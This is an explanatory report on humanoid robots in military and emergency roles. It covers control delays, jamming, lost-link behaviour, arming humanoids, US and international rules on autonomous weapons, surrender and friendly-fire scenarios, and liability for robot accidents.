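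Careful work can tolerate much longer delays. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), operators who could feel the robot's contact forces performed as well as usual with a round-trip delay of one second. At two seconds, their success rate at fitting a sample into a slot dropped from 90 to 65 percent.

### How far the robot walks before it stops

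Suppose a humanoid walks at 1.5 metres a second, the published speed of IHMC's robot Alex. The delay in the table is the time the picture takes to reach the operator plus the time the stop command takes to reach the robot. Multiplying the delay by the walking speed gives the distance the robot covers during that time.

The operator also needs about 0.2 seconds to react, which adds 0.3 metres, and the robot needs room to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for a four-legged robot, tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about one metre on flat ground. A humanoid's stopping distance may differ.

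| Delay | Distance during the delay | With reaction and stopping | What the operator can no longer prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 0.375 m | 1.7 m | Treading on something just in front of the robot |
| 1 second | 1.5 m | 2.8 m | Going through a nearby doorway, or over the top step of a staircase |
| 5 seconds | 7.5 m | 8.8 m | Crossing a room and walking into someone on the far side |

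A reaction time of 0.2 seconds is realistic only when the operator already knows what to look for. If the lieutenant searching the shelled house needs ten seconds to make sense of the video, the robot walks another 15 metres. Slowing the robot would help her much more than a faster radio, because at 0.3 metres a second it would walk only 1.5 metres during a five-second delay. The robot's own software could also stop it at an edge or in front of a person without waiting for her, but it would not keep the robot out of a room she would have told it to leave alone.

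### Poor pictures and jammed radios

Video needs more bandwidth than some links can provide. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that Starlink satellite terminals in Ukraine often provide as little as 10 megabits a second, which makes for poor video. Vadym Burukin, who runs the drone start-up Huless, says in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn’t fast enough for Ukraine’s combat robots* that fast driving requires at least 30 frames a second. He warns that at 10 frames a second, a fast robot could easily drive into a minefield or a tree.

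A low video frame rate matters less for a humanoid because it moves slowly. At ten frames a second, it moves 15 centimetres between frames, while a vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second moves a metre. Blurred detail is a bigger problem for the humanoid, because its operator may have to find a door handle or tell a phone from a pistol.

Sometimes the cameras are in the wrong places. Jorge Rivero, the retired US Marine who wrote the Modern War Institute article, operated a tracked bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. He once spent nearly 40 minutes inching it down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of its four cameras gave a clear view of the ground just ahead of its tracks, so he stopped every few metres to switch between them. His team sat exposed the whole time. A humanoid's head camera gives a higher viewpoint, but a crate in its arms would block its view of its feet.

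Rivero's team also regularly lost contact with the robot, especially when it was behind buildings or in ditches, and this was the most common reason its missions failed. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand, facing the danger the robot was meant to remove.

Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise. It matters a great deal in Ukraine because people still control most ground robots remotely, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* explains that Starlink terminals need GPS to locate themselves and connect to satellites, so heavy jamming can cut them off completely. An army can also jam its own equipment. The U.S. Army found in experiments that staff had to plan radio frequencies to keep their drones, radios and robots from interfering with one another.

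Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware* that a ground robot that loses its control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. The article reports more than 9,000 robotic supply missions in March 2026, so link failures have not made the machines useless, but it doesn't report how many missions failed because of lost links.

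Moving the operator closer can restore the link, but it may also put the operator in more danger. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* relays a report that Russian troops cut off from Starlink have had to control ground robots from handheld consoles nearby. The report comes from a Ukrainian military outlet, which has a reason to emphasize Russian difficulties, but American soldiers have also had to stay close to their robots. When a U.S. Army experimental platoon used robot dogs to help clear buildings, the operators moved with the leading squad.

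A working radio can also be dangerous, because an enemy can locate it by its transmissions. Turner (2026), in *Tactical Communication Survivability in the Hyper-Lethal Battlespace*, calls communication equipment a critical liability. He reports monthly losses in Ukraine of more than 3,000 Motorola radios and 300 Starlink terminals, and warns that a strike can follow detection within three minutes. A commander may therefore want the robot to stop transmitting, and needs to know what it will do while silent.

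### Too many robots for one person

The US Army has learned from exercises that remote control takes a lot of people. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) describes a July 2024 exercise in which a cavalry platoon carried out reconnaissance and security missions with four robotic combat vehicles. Soldiers controlled them from two other vehicles. Brigadier General Chad Chalfont said the platoon needed a third control vehicle to operate effectively and to use several radio networks. At its next exercise, in September, the unit used three control vehicles for the same four robots.

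Lacdan does not separate the strain of driving the robots from that of talking on the radio. The distinction may not matter much for staffing, since the same platoon had to steer the robots, communicate internally and report to its company commander. Colonel Scott Shaw told Lacdan that the Army in some cases has a ratio of "two Soldiers to one robot". The aim is for one soldier to control many robots.

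The experimental platoon was no more lightly staffed. Its ground section had nine soldiers for three tracked or wheeled robots and two robot dogs, according to the U.S. Army. Each vehicle had one soldier to drive it and another to lead the team and control its weapon. The soldiers became proficient with all the equipment within a week, which suggests the controls were not especially hard to learn. Coordinating the machines with everyone else was harder, and riflemen often started fighting before the robots could make first contact. None of these robots was a humanoid, so planners can treat the numbers as a warning but cannot use them directly as a staffing rule.

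Supervised autonomy should reduce the workload, but the average workload can hide moments when several robots need help at once. If one person supervises four humanoids, and each needs help a fifth of the time at random moments, the supervisor would be busy 80 percent of the time. When one robot needs help, the chance that at least one of the other three needs it too is 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). With two supervisors, the chance that at least two of the other three robots need help, leaving nobody free, is about 10 percent.

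Real requests for help are also likely to come in clusters, because smoke, nightfall or jamming could affect all four robots at once. The supervisor would then be most overloaded when the robots most needed a person.

A busy supervisor is likely to accept whatever the software suggests. The best-known evidence of excessive trust comes from an experiment reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot first guided 26 people on an ordinary task, and half of them saw it guide badly. A few minutes later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm, and all 26 people followed the robot's directions. They were members of the public in a hurry, not trained operators, but soldiers and firefighters also have to act quickly on incomplete information.

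Good performance can also encourage operators to approve requests without examining them. If a robot asks for approval 200 times in a shift and is right 98 percent of the time, four of its requests are mistakes. Spending ten seconds on each request would take 33 minutes, and an operator who has just approved 60 good requests in a row has little reason to examine the next one.

### What the robot does when nobody answers

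Lost-link behaviour is what a robot is programmed to do when it can no longer communicate with its operator. The main options are to freeze, sit down, retreat, finish the current task or continue the mission.

Even cautious responses to a lost link need detailed rules, as Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot shows. The company's older *Spot User Guide* says that Spot sits three seconds after losing its connection and shuts off its motors after eight. That would be dangerous on a staircase, so a later update, described in Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot Software Release Version 3.1*, makes Spot leave the stairs first, usually by going down. Users can turn this off. They can also have Spot walk back along its recent path to regain contact, but Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* cautions that this may make things worse in some surroundings.

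Stopping is harder for a humanoid, because it has to keep its balance. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university project, explains that suddenly braking the joints would turn the robot into a standing pendulum and make it fall. A humanoid therefore has to keep its motors and balance software running to freeze in place. Sitting down uses less power but needs a clear, level space and a controlled movement.

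The table applies the five options to a robot carrying a wounded soldier away from the front, one closing a valve at a fire, and one guarding the gate of a base.

| Option | Carrying a casualty | Closing a valve | Guarding a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Leaves him in the open | Leaves the valve half closed | Keeps watching, with the gate shut |
| Sit down | May drop or pin him | Safe once the hand has let go | Stops guarding if it also powers off |
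| Retreat | May carry him back towards the fighting | Safe if it has not yet touched the valve | Leaves the gate unguarded |
| Finish the task | Takes him to the medics | Carries out an order that may be out of date | Completes the check in progress |
| Continue the mission | Goes back for someone else | Moves on to the next valve | Goes on admitting people from a stored list |

It is usually best for a casualty if the robot carrying him continues to the medics. Retreating the way it came makes sense for a scout, but here it would return him to the place where he was wounded. If the robot cannot reach the medics, it should look for cover and put him down gently. Going back for another casualty after delivering him would send an expensive robot along a route that may have become impassable, with no medic to choose whom it should pick up next.

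The best option depends on how far the job has got. A robot that has not reached the valve can withdraw. If it is halfway through closing a gas valve on the incident commander's order, finishing is probably safer than leaving gas flowing. But finishing could be disastrous if the valve supplies cooling water and the fire has spread since the order. In either case the robot should leave the next valve alone, because the commander approved closing only one.

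If the robot at the gate loses contact, it should stay where it is and keep the barrier shut, and the lost link should alert a human guard. If it sat down and powered off instead, an enemy who learned this could disable it with a jammer. Admitting people from a stored list is tolerable for a depot at noon, but the list would not reflect a pass reported stolen ten minutes ago. The robot should not detain anyone while no officer can contact it.

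Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes a ground robot that defended an intersection for 45 days. It had a remote operator and constant drone surveillance, so its success doesn't show how a robot would perform if cut off from them.

### What the commander must settle beforehand

Each option in the table favours some people or aims over others, so choosing one is a command decision, even if it looks like a technical setting. Someone has to make that decision before the link fails. An engineer who sets every robot to sit down when the link fails has decided that the wounded man will wait in the open. The engineer may have had good reasons, such as protecting bystanders at a factory, and may never have imagined a casualty.

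The controls for such decisions already exist on some robots. Boston Dynamics' *Release Notes* describe a service that lets users specify what Spot does when it loses communication. To make the choice her own, a commander must know what the robot can reliably do without contact, and specify:

- how long the silence must last before the rule applies
- what the robot should do at each stage of the job
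- where it may go, and for how long
- which actions always need a new order, such as entering another building or touching a person
- what should make it abandon the plan, such as a blocked route
- what it should do when contact returns

Designers need to choose carefully how long the robot waits after losing contact before it reacts. If it reacts after half a second, every brief dropout will interrupt its work. If it waits three seconds and keeps walking, it covers 4.5 metres with nobody in control. It could pause after half a second and start its lost-link behaviour only after ten seconds.

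For a robot evacuating a casualty, the order might be: "If you lose contact for ten seconds after picking him up, take him to the aid post by the northern track. Do not enter any building. If the track is blocked or twenty minutes pass, find cover, put him down and stay beside him." Someone should test the order with the radio switched off and tell the medics what to expect.

The order also needs to cover messages that get no answer. If the commander in Hepworth and colleagues' casualty vehicle story had decided in advance what to do about unanswered messages, the detour would have been a command decision.

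### Does jamming force greater autonomy?

Supporters of autonomy argue that a robot must be able to act without its link to the operator, because otherwise an enemy with a cheap jammer could stop a whole fleet. The degraded links in DARPA's 2015 contest had already pushed teams toward autonomy. Norinco's humanoid Fuxi would be vulnerable to jamming whenever an operator steered it by radio.

The argument for autonomy is convincing for movement, because a robot that cannot keep its balance, avoid a hole or find its way back without a radio is a poor choice for a battlefield. The argument is much less convincing for decisions on the mission. Losing the link does not make the software better at judging whether a man at a gate is dangerous, and it removes the person who might have corrected a mistake. According to RAND, the autonomous capabilities of today's ground robots are still mostly limited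 to specific uses.

Armies can also avoid jamming by controlling a robot through a fibre-optic cable, which carries commands and video as light that a jammer cannot affect. Ukrainian forces have tested ground robots with such cables, and Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025) notes that the cables work in towns and rough terrain, without a clear line of sight. But they limit the robot's range, can tangle on rocks and plants, and can be severed by an explosion. A humanoid searching one house might need only a hundred metres of cable, though a closing door or its own feet could still damage it. An aerial drone can also relay the radio signal. The U.S. Army found that this extended the range of its ground robots, although the drone's own radio can still be jammed.

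A robot depends less on the link when its task is narrow. If it only has to carry a box 50 metres along a fixed path, it can finish without help. Preset limits can let it finish somewhat longer jobs alone, as in the order about the casualty. These measures will sometimes make the robot stop when one allowed to do more would have succeeded, so an army losing soldiers on its supply routes may reasonably accept more risk from autonomy there, particularly if no civilians are nearby.

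Some missions will still depend on judgement that the commander can neither exercise in time nor put into an order beforehand. If the robot would have to choose how to treat people, and no reliable link is possible, the commander should consider not sending it. That may mean waiting, using another route or abandoning the mission. It may also mean sending a soldier, as Rivero's team did when its robot lost contact near a bomb, so the commander has to weigh the danger to that soldier.

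## Arming a humanoid robot

Losing contact with a robot is far more dangerous when it is armed. Most armed robots carry their weapons on purpose-built mounts, such as the remotely operated weapon station on the US Army's ORIGIN vehicle. A humanoid robot may not need a mount, because its hands could hold a rifle made for a soldier. Mike LeBlanc, a former US Marine who co-founded Foundation, presents this as an advantage in CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*. He expects humanoids to get into Humvees, pick up M4 rifles and stand behind heavy machine guns, all designed for people.

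The step from support to combat could therefore be short, although the robots' hands are still a weak point. LeBlanc says hands need one of the biggest hardware advances in humanoid robotics. The Business Standard's *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?* reports that the hands of Foundation's current model, the Phantom MK-1, have limited strength and movement. An army that only wants an armed robot can already put a gun on a tracked vehicle, which is more stable than a humanoid.

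A weapon mount also makes a robot's purpose visible, whereas a humanoid trained to fire a rifle looks the same as one trained to stack boxes. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, and The Business Standard reports that many firms still object to arming humanoids. But a customer might need only new software and an ordinary rifle to arm a humanoid, so a maker could not keep such a pledge just by refusing to sell mounts.

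### What developers and armies propose

American companies mostly talk about what armed humanoids might do one day. Army Times' *Could humanoid robots be used to fire mortars?* introduces an interview with an emerging robotics company about "dangerous, simple tasks" such as breaching doors and firing certain weapons. These tasks are simple only if a person still chooses the target and decides whether to breach the door.

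Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says people should remain responsible for decisions to kill. According to The Business Standard, he also accepts that some situations might call for an autonomous response. A sudden attack is the obvious example, but it would also give an operator the least chance of catching a mistake.

The Business Standard adds that weapon-related testing is "reportedly" under way in Ukraine but does not describe the tests. Other accounts of the Phantom's trial there describe supply work and planned reconnaissance, so the claim needs better evidence.

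Chinese military writers have been more explicit. According to Reuters, a July 2025 article in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, argued that humanoids could eventually move "from supporting combat toward primary combat". The article also discussed how a robot might receive permission to fire on a living target that a person had verified. In August 2026, two days after the humanoid games in Beijing, the newspaper urged researchers to move technology faster from laboratories to training grounds for robotic "combatants".

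In a study published in August 2025, researchers at a test centre of the National University of Defense Technology modelled an assault on an enemy-held building, using equipment they thought could be available in five to ten years. Six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or uncrewed vehicles, would split between two assault teams and clear the building room by room alongside soldiers. The study does not specify the robots' weapons, how they would deal with civilians, or their rules of engagement, which are the orders that govern when a force may shoot.

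A technical study can reasonably leave rules of engagement to commanders. Leaving out civilians is a bigger problem, because they affect how well the plan works. A team that has to find out who is behind each door moves more slowly than one that treats everybody inside as an enemy, which gives the defenders more time. If the model contained no civilians, it probably overestimates how effective the robots would be in an inhabited town.

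Later in 2025 the Chinese command responsible for Taiwan released an AI-generated video of military robots, including humanoids, overwhelming the island's defences. The video is propaganda and does not show what the robots can actually do. Dean Fankhauser of the advisory firm Robozaps told The Business Standard that a major combat role for humanoids in a conflict over Taiwan would be unrealistic today, though he thinks the technology could advance greatly within a decade.

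Other machines will probably get armed autonomy before humanoids do. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes US Army guidance from October 2026 on fielding autonomous artillery, other fires and breaching systems by the 2028 fiscal year. Humanoids are not among these systems. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command for uncrewed systems and wants it in initial operation by 1 October 2027. These organisations' decisions about target approval for vehicles and drones are likely to shape the rules for humanoids too.

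### The case for giving it a weapon

LeBlanc mainly argues that an armed humanoid seems frightening until people think of the alternative as "someone's son or daughter". Entering a defended building is extremely dangerous, and sending a robot instead could save a soldier's life. But an unarmed robot could go in too, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on the weapon.

Suppose an army has to search 100 houses. Eighty are empty, 15 shelter only civilians and five contain gunmen. An unarmed robot could enter all 100 ahead of the soldiers and show them which five are dangerous. Arming it would help only in those five, where soldiers might otherwise have to fight their way in. This could save several lives, but the robot would also take a weapon into the 15 houses with only civilians inside. The army could avoid that by sending in an unarmed robot first and an armed one only where there are gunmen,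 though this would require a second machine and take longer.

Supporters also point out that a robot feels neither fear nor anger, so it will not shoot out of panic or to avenge a friend. However, a person may still choose its targets, and the robot will act on an angry operator's approval just as it would on a calm one's. Robots also lack pity, which has sometimes stopped soldiers from shooting. A robot's lack of fear and anger protects civilians only if the commander is willing to lose the robot, and a commander with only one left may not be.

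LeBlanc compares armed robots with landmines and with pits full of spikes, which hurt anyone who touches them. He argues that adding artificial intelligence can only improve on that. Armies do already use weapons that cannot tell a soldier from a child, but the comparison sets a very low standard. More than 150 states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because of the civilians they kill, although the United States and China have not joined. A robot can also walk into a house, while a mine stays where someone put it, so a robot could kill people no mine would have reached, even if it distinguished between people better than a mine in every encounter.

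He also says it makes little sense to hold off if America's adversaries keep investing. That is a good reason to study armed humanoids and prepare defences against them. Whether software should choose the targets is a separate question, because an army can keep up with a rival's robots and still require a person to make that choice.

### The case against

An armed robot might shoot the wrong person, as soldiers sometimes do. A fair test would compare their mistakes in the same buildings, with actors playing fighters, civilians and people who are hard to classify. Until an army runs such trials, it remains unproven whether humanoids would make more or fewer mistakes than soldiers. It is safer to assume they would make more, because current robots have trouble in unfamiliar places.

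Correctly recognising a gunman would not settle whether to shoot. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the law of war also requires forces to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Whether a shot meets those requirements depends on why the attack matters and who else might be hit. A robot could help by sending pictures of the next room, but somebody still has to weigh the danger to anyone in it against the purpose of the mission.

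The history of reconnaissance drones suggests that commanders may also use force more readily when they risk only a machine, although they can instead use the machine to wait longer before using force. The UN human rights office is concerned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. At present, such groups would have little reason to buy even a cheap humanoid able to use any rifle, because small aerial drones are cheaper, easier to get and more reliable.

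Some opponents would object even to a robot that made fewer mistakes than a soldier. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, says the rule should be that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Developers can answer that a person will approve every target, which is a good answer if the approval still reflects that person's judgement when the robot fires.

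### What current rules require

The law of war already applies to armed robots, whatever their shape. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and not attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Special rules for autonomous weapons are much less settled. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that even the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

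In the United States, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators of an armed system be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the system uses force. The directive's glossary does not define that phrase, and the text does not require a person to approve every shot. The more specific requirements include realistic testing, legal review and controls that a trained operator can understand.

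If a weapon can select and attack targets by itself, three senior officials must normally approve it before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt, but only if they select objects such as incoming missiles. A humanoid that selected people as targets would therefore need the review.

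A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous" and does not need the senior review. Its software may still track the target and choose when to fire. The arrangement in the PLA Daily article, in which a person verifies a target and a robot then shoots, would probably count as semi-autonomous if the US Army adopted it.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the directive in 2023, told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon or cover early laboratory work and experiments, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the rules, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the directive works.

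The American rules were unsettled during 2026. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. But on 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, which implies that the directive was still in force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so anyone planning to arm a robot would need to check which text applies.

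Congress could make the standard harder to drop by passing a U.S. Senate bill (2026) that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require personnel to monitor deployed autonomous weapons consistently. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft defence act for 2027, finished on 10 June. The rules have no force unless Congress enacts them.

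Other governments use similarly open wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It also reports that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in September 2025. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that weapons using artificial intelligence should remain under human control. Human control could mean a person approves each shot, or only that a person verified the target some time before. The ministry's statement does not specify either requirement, so it is hard to say which armed humanoids it would rule out.

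International talks have not produced a binding rule either. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

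Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations rejected even the word "negotiate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief still called the outcome a "significant achievement", with some justification, because the parties now have a mandate to draft something after more than a decade of discussion.

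The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The ban would cover a humanoid that chose people to shoot, but it might not cover one that fired only at people chosen by an operator. Whether a robot was banned could therefore depend on how "chosen" was defined.

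### When an unarmed robot becomes a weapon

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The table shows how the 2023 text would probably apply to the same humanoid in five roles.

| What the humanoid does | Who selects the target | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Carries ammunition | Soldiers elsewhere | Outside the directive |
| Reports where a gunman is | The person who orders fire | Robot outside the directive |
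| Fires each shot on an operator's command | Operator | Covered, without senior review |
| Fires on a person the operator selected, when the software judges best | Operator | Covered, without senior review |
| Selects a person and fires | Software | Covered, with senior review |

This exclusion is sensible, because an army should not need three senior officials to approve a machine that carries water. But the directive's reviews come before development and before first use. That timing suits a missile, which is a weapon from the start of its design, better than it suits a humanoid. A humanoid bought to carry supplies is unarmed at both points, and somebody could give it a rifle and the software to fire it months later.

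The directive would then apply. It forbids senior commanders, unless they have the necessary approval, to use or modify a weapon so that it selects targets by itself. But somebody has to notice that the robot's role has changed. A platoon under attack may be too busy to notice, and a technician who installs an update may see it as just another manual skill.

An army could require a weapons review before anyone trains a humanoid to aim or fire, even if the robot has no weapon yet. The rule would have to exempt ordinary gripping and carrying, since a robot that can hold a drill can probably hold a rifle. It also wouldn't cover an unarmed scouting robot when a mortar crew uses its reports to aim. The crew and their commander must still follow the law of war, but the robot's recognition software may never have had a weapons review.

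### A man surrenders after the operator approves the shot

An operator sees an enemy soldier with a rifle at the far end of a corridor and approves him as a target. The robot needs four seconds to get a clear line of fire. After two and a half seconds, the man drops his rifle and raises his hands.

If pictures take half a second to reach the operator and commands take half a second to reach the robot, the operator sees the raised hands at 3.0 seconds. The operator needs one second to understand and react, so the stop command arrives at 4.5 seconds, after the robot has fired.

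The man was a lawful target when the operator approved him, but the law of war protected him once he clearly surrendered. The operator made a reasonable decision and the robot carried it out exactly, yet shooting the man was unlawful by the time it fired. Directive 3000.09 requires a person to select the target but lets a semi-autonomous weapon time its own shot, so that requirement alone would not prevent this. The directive also requires attacks to stay within the time and place that the commander and operator intended. That could protect the man, but only if someone turns it into a time limit of a few seconds.

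One solution is to make approvals expire, for example after one second. The robot would then have to send a new picture once it had a clear line of fire, and the operator would see the raised hands and refuse. If the man had not surrendered, the extra exchange would give him two more seconds to hide or shoot, so soldiers behind the robot might object to the rule.

Expiry reduces the gap but does not eliminate it. With one second of delay and one second for the operator to react, the operator cannot respond to anything that happens in the last two seconds before the shot. A soldier in the corridor also needs time to react, but he sees the man directly and can stop much sooner.

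The robot's own software would have to cover those two seconds. The ICRC has cautioned that autonomous weapons may not reliably interpret signs of surrender, which can depend on context, conduct and intent. But the software could hold fire at any possible sign, such as an open hand or a dropped weapon, and prompt the operator to look again, even if it could not confirm a surrender.

That would often be the right setting, because wrongly killing a person is worse than a needless pause that might lose the army a machine. Some enemy soldiers would try to exploit it by pretending to surrender, even though the law of war forbids them to do so in order to kill. The pause would be much harder to justify if a false surrender exposed soldiers close behind the robot. The software could also miss an unconscious man, or one who calls out from behind a table in a language it does not recognise.

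Accepting a surrender takes more than holding fire. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to uncrewed ground vehicles, so a robot can play a part, but a person has to tell the prisoner where to go and arrange for someone to receive him. If an army sends an armed humanoid into a building without arranging this, a fighter inside may have no safe way to surrender.

### A robot is mistaken for a soldier

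An operator and targeting software could both mistake a friendly humanoid robot for an enemy soldier. For example, a neighbouring platoon's robot might be standing at an upstairs window at dusk. The operator sees a warm, upright figure with a rifle, the software labels it an enemy soldier, and the operator approves the target.

Human approval adds little protection here, because the operator sees the same misleading picture as the software. Losing the robot would matter less than the harm to people nearby. The shots could kill soldiers following it or a family in the next room, and the neighbouring platoon might mistake the gunfire for an enemy attack and shoot back. An enemy who mistook the robot for a soldier could do the same harm to the people around it.

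Foundation's idea of using a robot with a human heat signature as a decoy would make such mistakes more likely, because a decoy works by looking like a soldier. An enemy could also try to cause them. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by an AI system's target recommendation. He also asked about adversaries who might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting American troops or civilians. His letter concerns autonomous weapons in general, but human-shaped machines on the battlefield would add to the problem.

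The operator needs more than the picture to avoid the mistake. The robot could transmit an identifying signal, but an enemy might use the signal to find it. A shared map could show where friendly robots are, but a robot's position would go out of date as soon as the robot lost its link. A visible marking works without a radio, but it is hard to see at dusk and easy to copy. An army would probably need at least two of these, and a rule against firing on a lone figure near a friendly unit without first calling that unit.

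Once armies expect to meet humanoids, a gun may make the opposite and worse mistake of classifying a person as a robot. Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that automatically select objects as targets to defend a base against a sudden or overwhelming attack. An enemy humanoid is an object, so an army could plausibly set a gun at the base to fire on humanoids under that exemption.

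Suppose the gun's software misidentifies 1 percent of people as robots. If 500 civilians fled past the base during an attack, it would mark about five of them as targets. A supervisor could stop the gun, but the exemption is meant for attacks that may leave no time to check each target. A gun that fires automatically should therefore treat every human-shaped figure as a person unless evidence other than its shape, such as a confirmed radio signal, shows that it is a robot.

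## Who answers for the robot, and who else can control it

A humanoid robot can injure someone even when it is unarmed and no enemy is nearby. Suppose a 1.75-metre robot is carrying crates across an American army depot under supervised autonomy, with one operator watching it and three other robots. As it passes a civilian delivery driver standing behind her van, it slips on wet concrete, falls on her and breaks her leg.

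The robots used to halt whenever a person was within two metres, which delayed deliveries. A week before the accident, the software supplier sent an update that cut this distance to one metre. A depot technician installed it, and nobody repeated the safety tests. On the morning of the accident, the commander moved the robots' route into the yard where visitors park. Eight seconds before the fall, the operator's screen showed a warning about the slippery surface, but the operator was busy freeing another robot.

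A robot 1.75 metres tall can hit someone about that far away when it falls. Under the old setting, the robot would have stopped before the driver was within that distance, so the update probably mattered more than anything the operator did in the last eight seconds.

| Party | Duty | Possible failure | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Choose a route and limits that suit the robot | Sent it through a yard open to visitors | The order, and what she knew about the robot's limits |
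| Operator | Watch the robot and stop it when necessary | Missed the warning | What the screen showed, and what else needed attention |
| Agency | Test the robot, train and staff the team, control updates | Installed the update without a new test | Test reports, staffing decisions, installation log |
| Manufacturer | Design a reasonably safe robot and warn of its dangers | Gave no warning about wet concrete | Design tests, the manual, reports of earlier falls |
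| Software supplier | Avoid adding dangers when changing the software | Ignored how far a falling robot reaches | The old and new versions, and the reason for the change |

On these facts, the agency and the software supplier bear the most responsibility. The commander has a good defence if nobody told her about the shorter distance. The operator could not attend to two robots at once, and the agency had chosen to assign both to one person.

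Without records, the operator would probably get the blame for being the last person who could have stopped the robot. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. To prevent this, the robot should record its software version, its distance setting, its sensor readings and every order it receives. The control station should record when each warning appeared and what the operator was doing. The agency should keep its own copy of these records, because the supplier may become a defendant.

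People may not be able to tell from a log why a trained network produced a movement, and a recorded approval doesn't show that the operator understood the request.

### Compensation and blame

The driver could seek compensation in several ways. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim against the government for its employees' negligence. But it excludes claims based on many policy choices, which might include the decision to give one operator four robots. It also excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime.

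She could also sue the manufacturer and the software supplier. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The software supplier could use this defence only if the agency had approved the one-metre distance. Installing an update that nobody had examined would probably not count as approval.

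Some philosophers argue that learning machines leave a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. Andreas Matthias made the argument in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. In outline, it runs:

1. People are to blame for harm only if they could have foreseen and controlled it.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning machine does in a new situation.
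3. So nobody is to blame for some of the harm it causes.

The second premise requires too much foresight in the depot case. People can know that a walking robot may fall and injure someone nearby without predicting the exact slip. A commander is also responsible for her own orders, whatever the robot then does, and product law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software.

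However, compensation does not always settle who is to blame. If five people each made a small and fairly reasonable decision, the driver may get her money even though no one deserves serious punishment. The same is true of many lorry accidents, so this objection is not specific to robots.

The gap is more worrying when a robot kills someone in war. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, or in some legal systems recklessness, and a commander who reasonably trusted a robot may have had none of these. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that weapons whose decisions nobody can interpret may obscure human accountability. An army could narrow the gap by requiring a named officer to accept the robot's known faults in writing before anyone uses it, which would give the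 officer a strong reason to find out what those faults are.

### European rules and the military exemption

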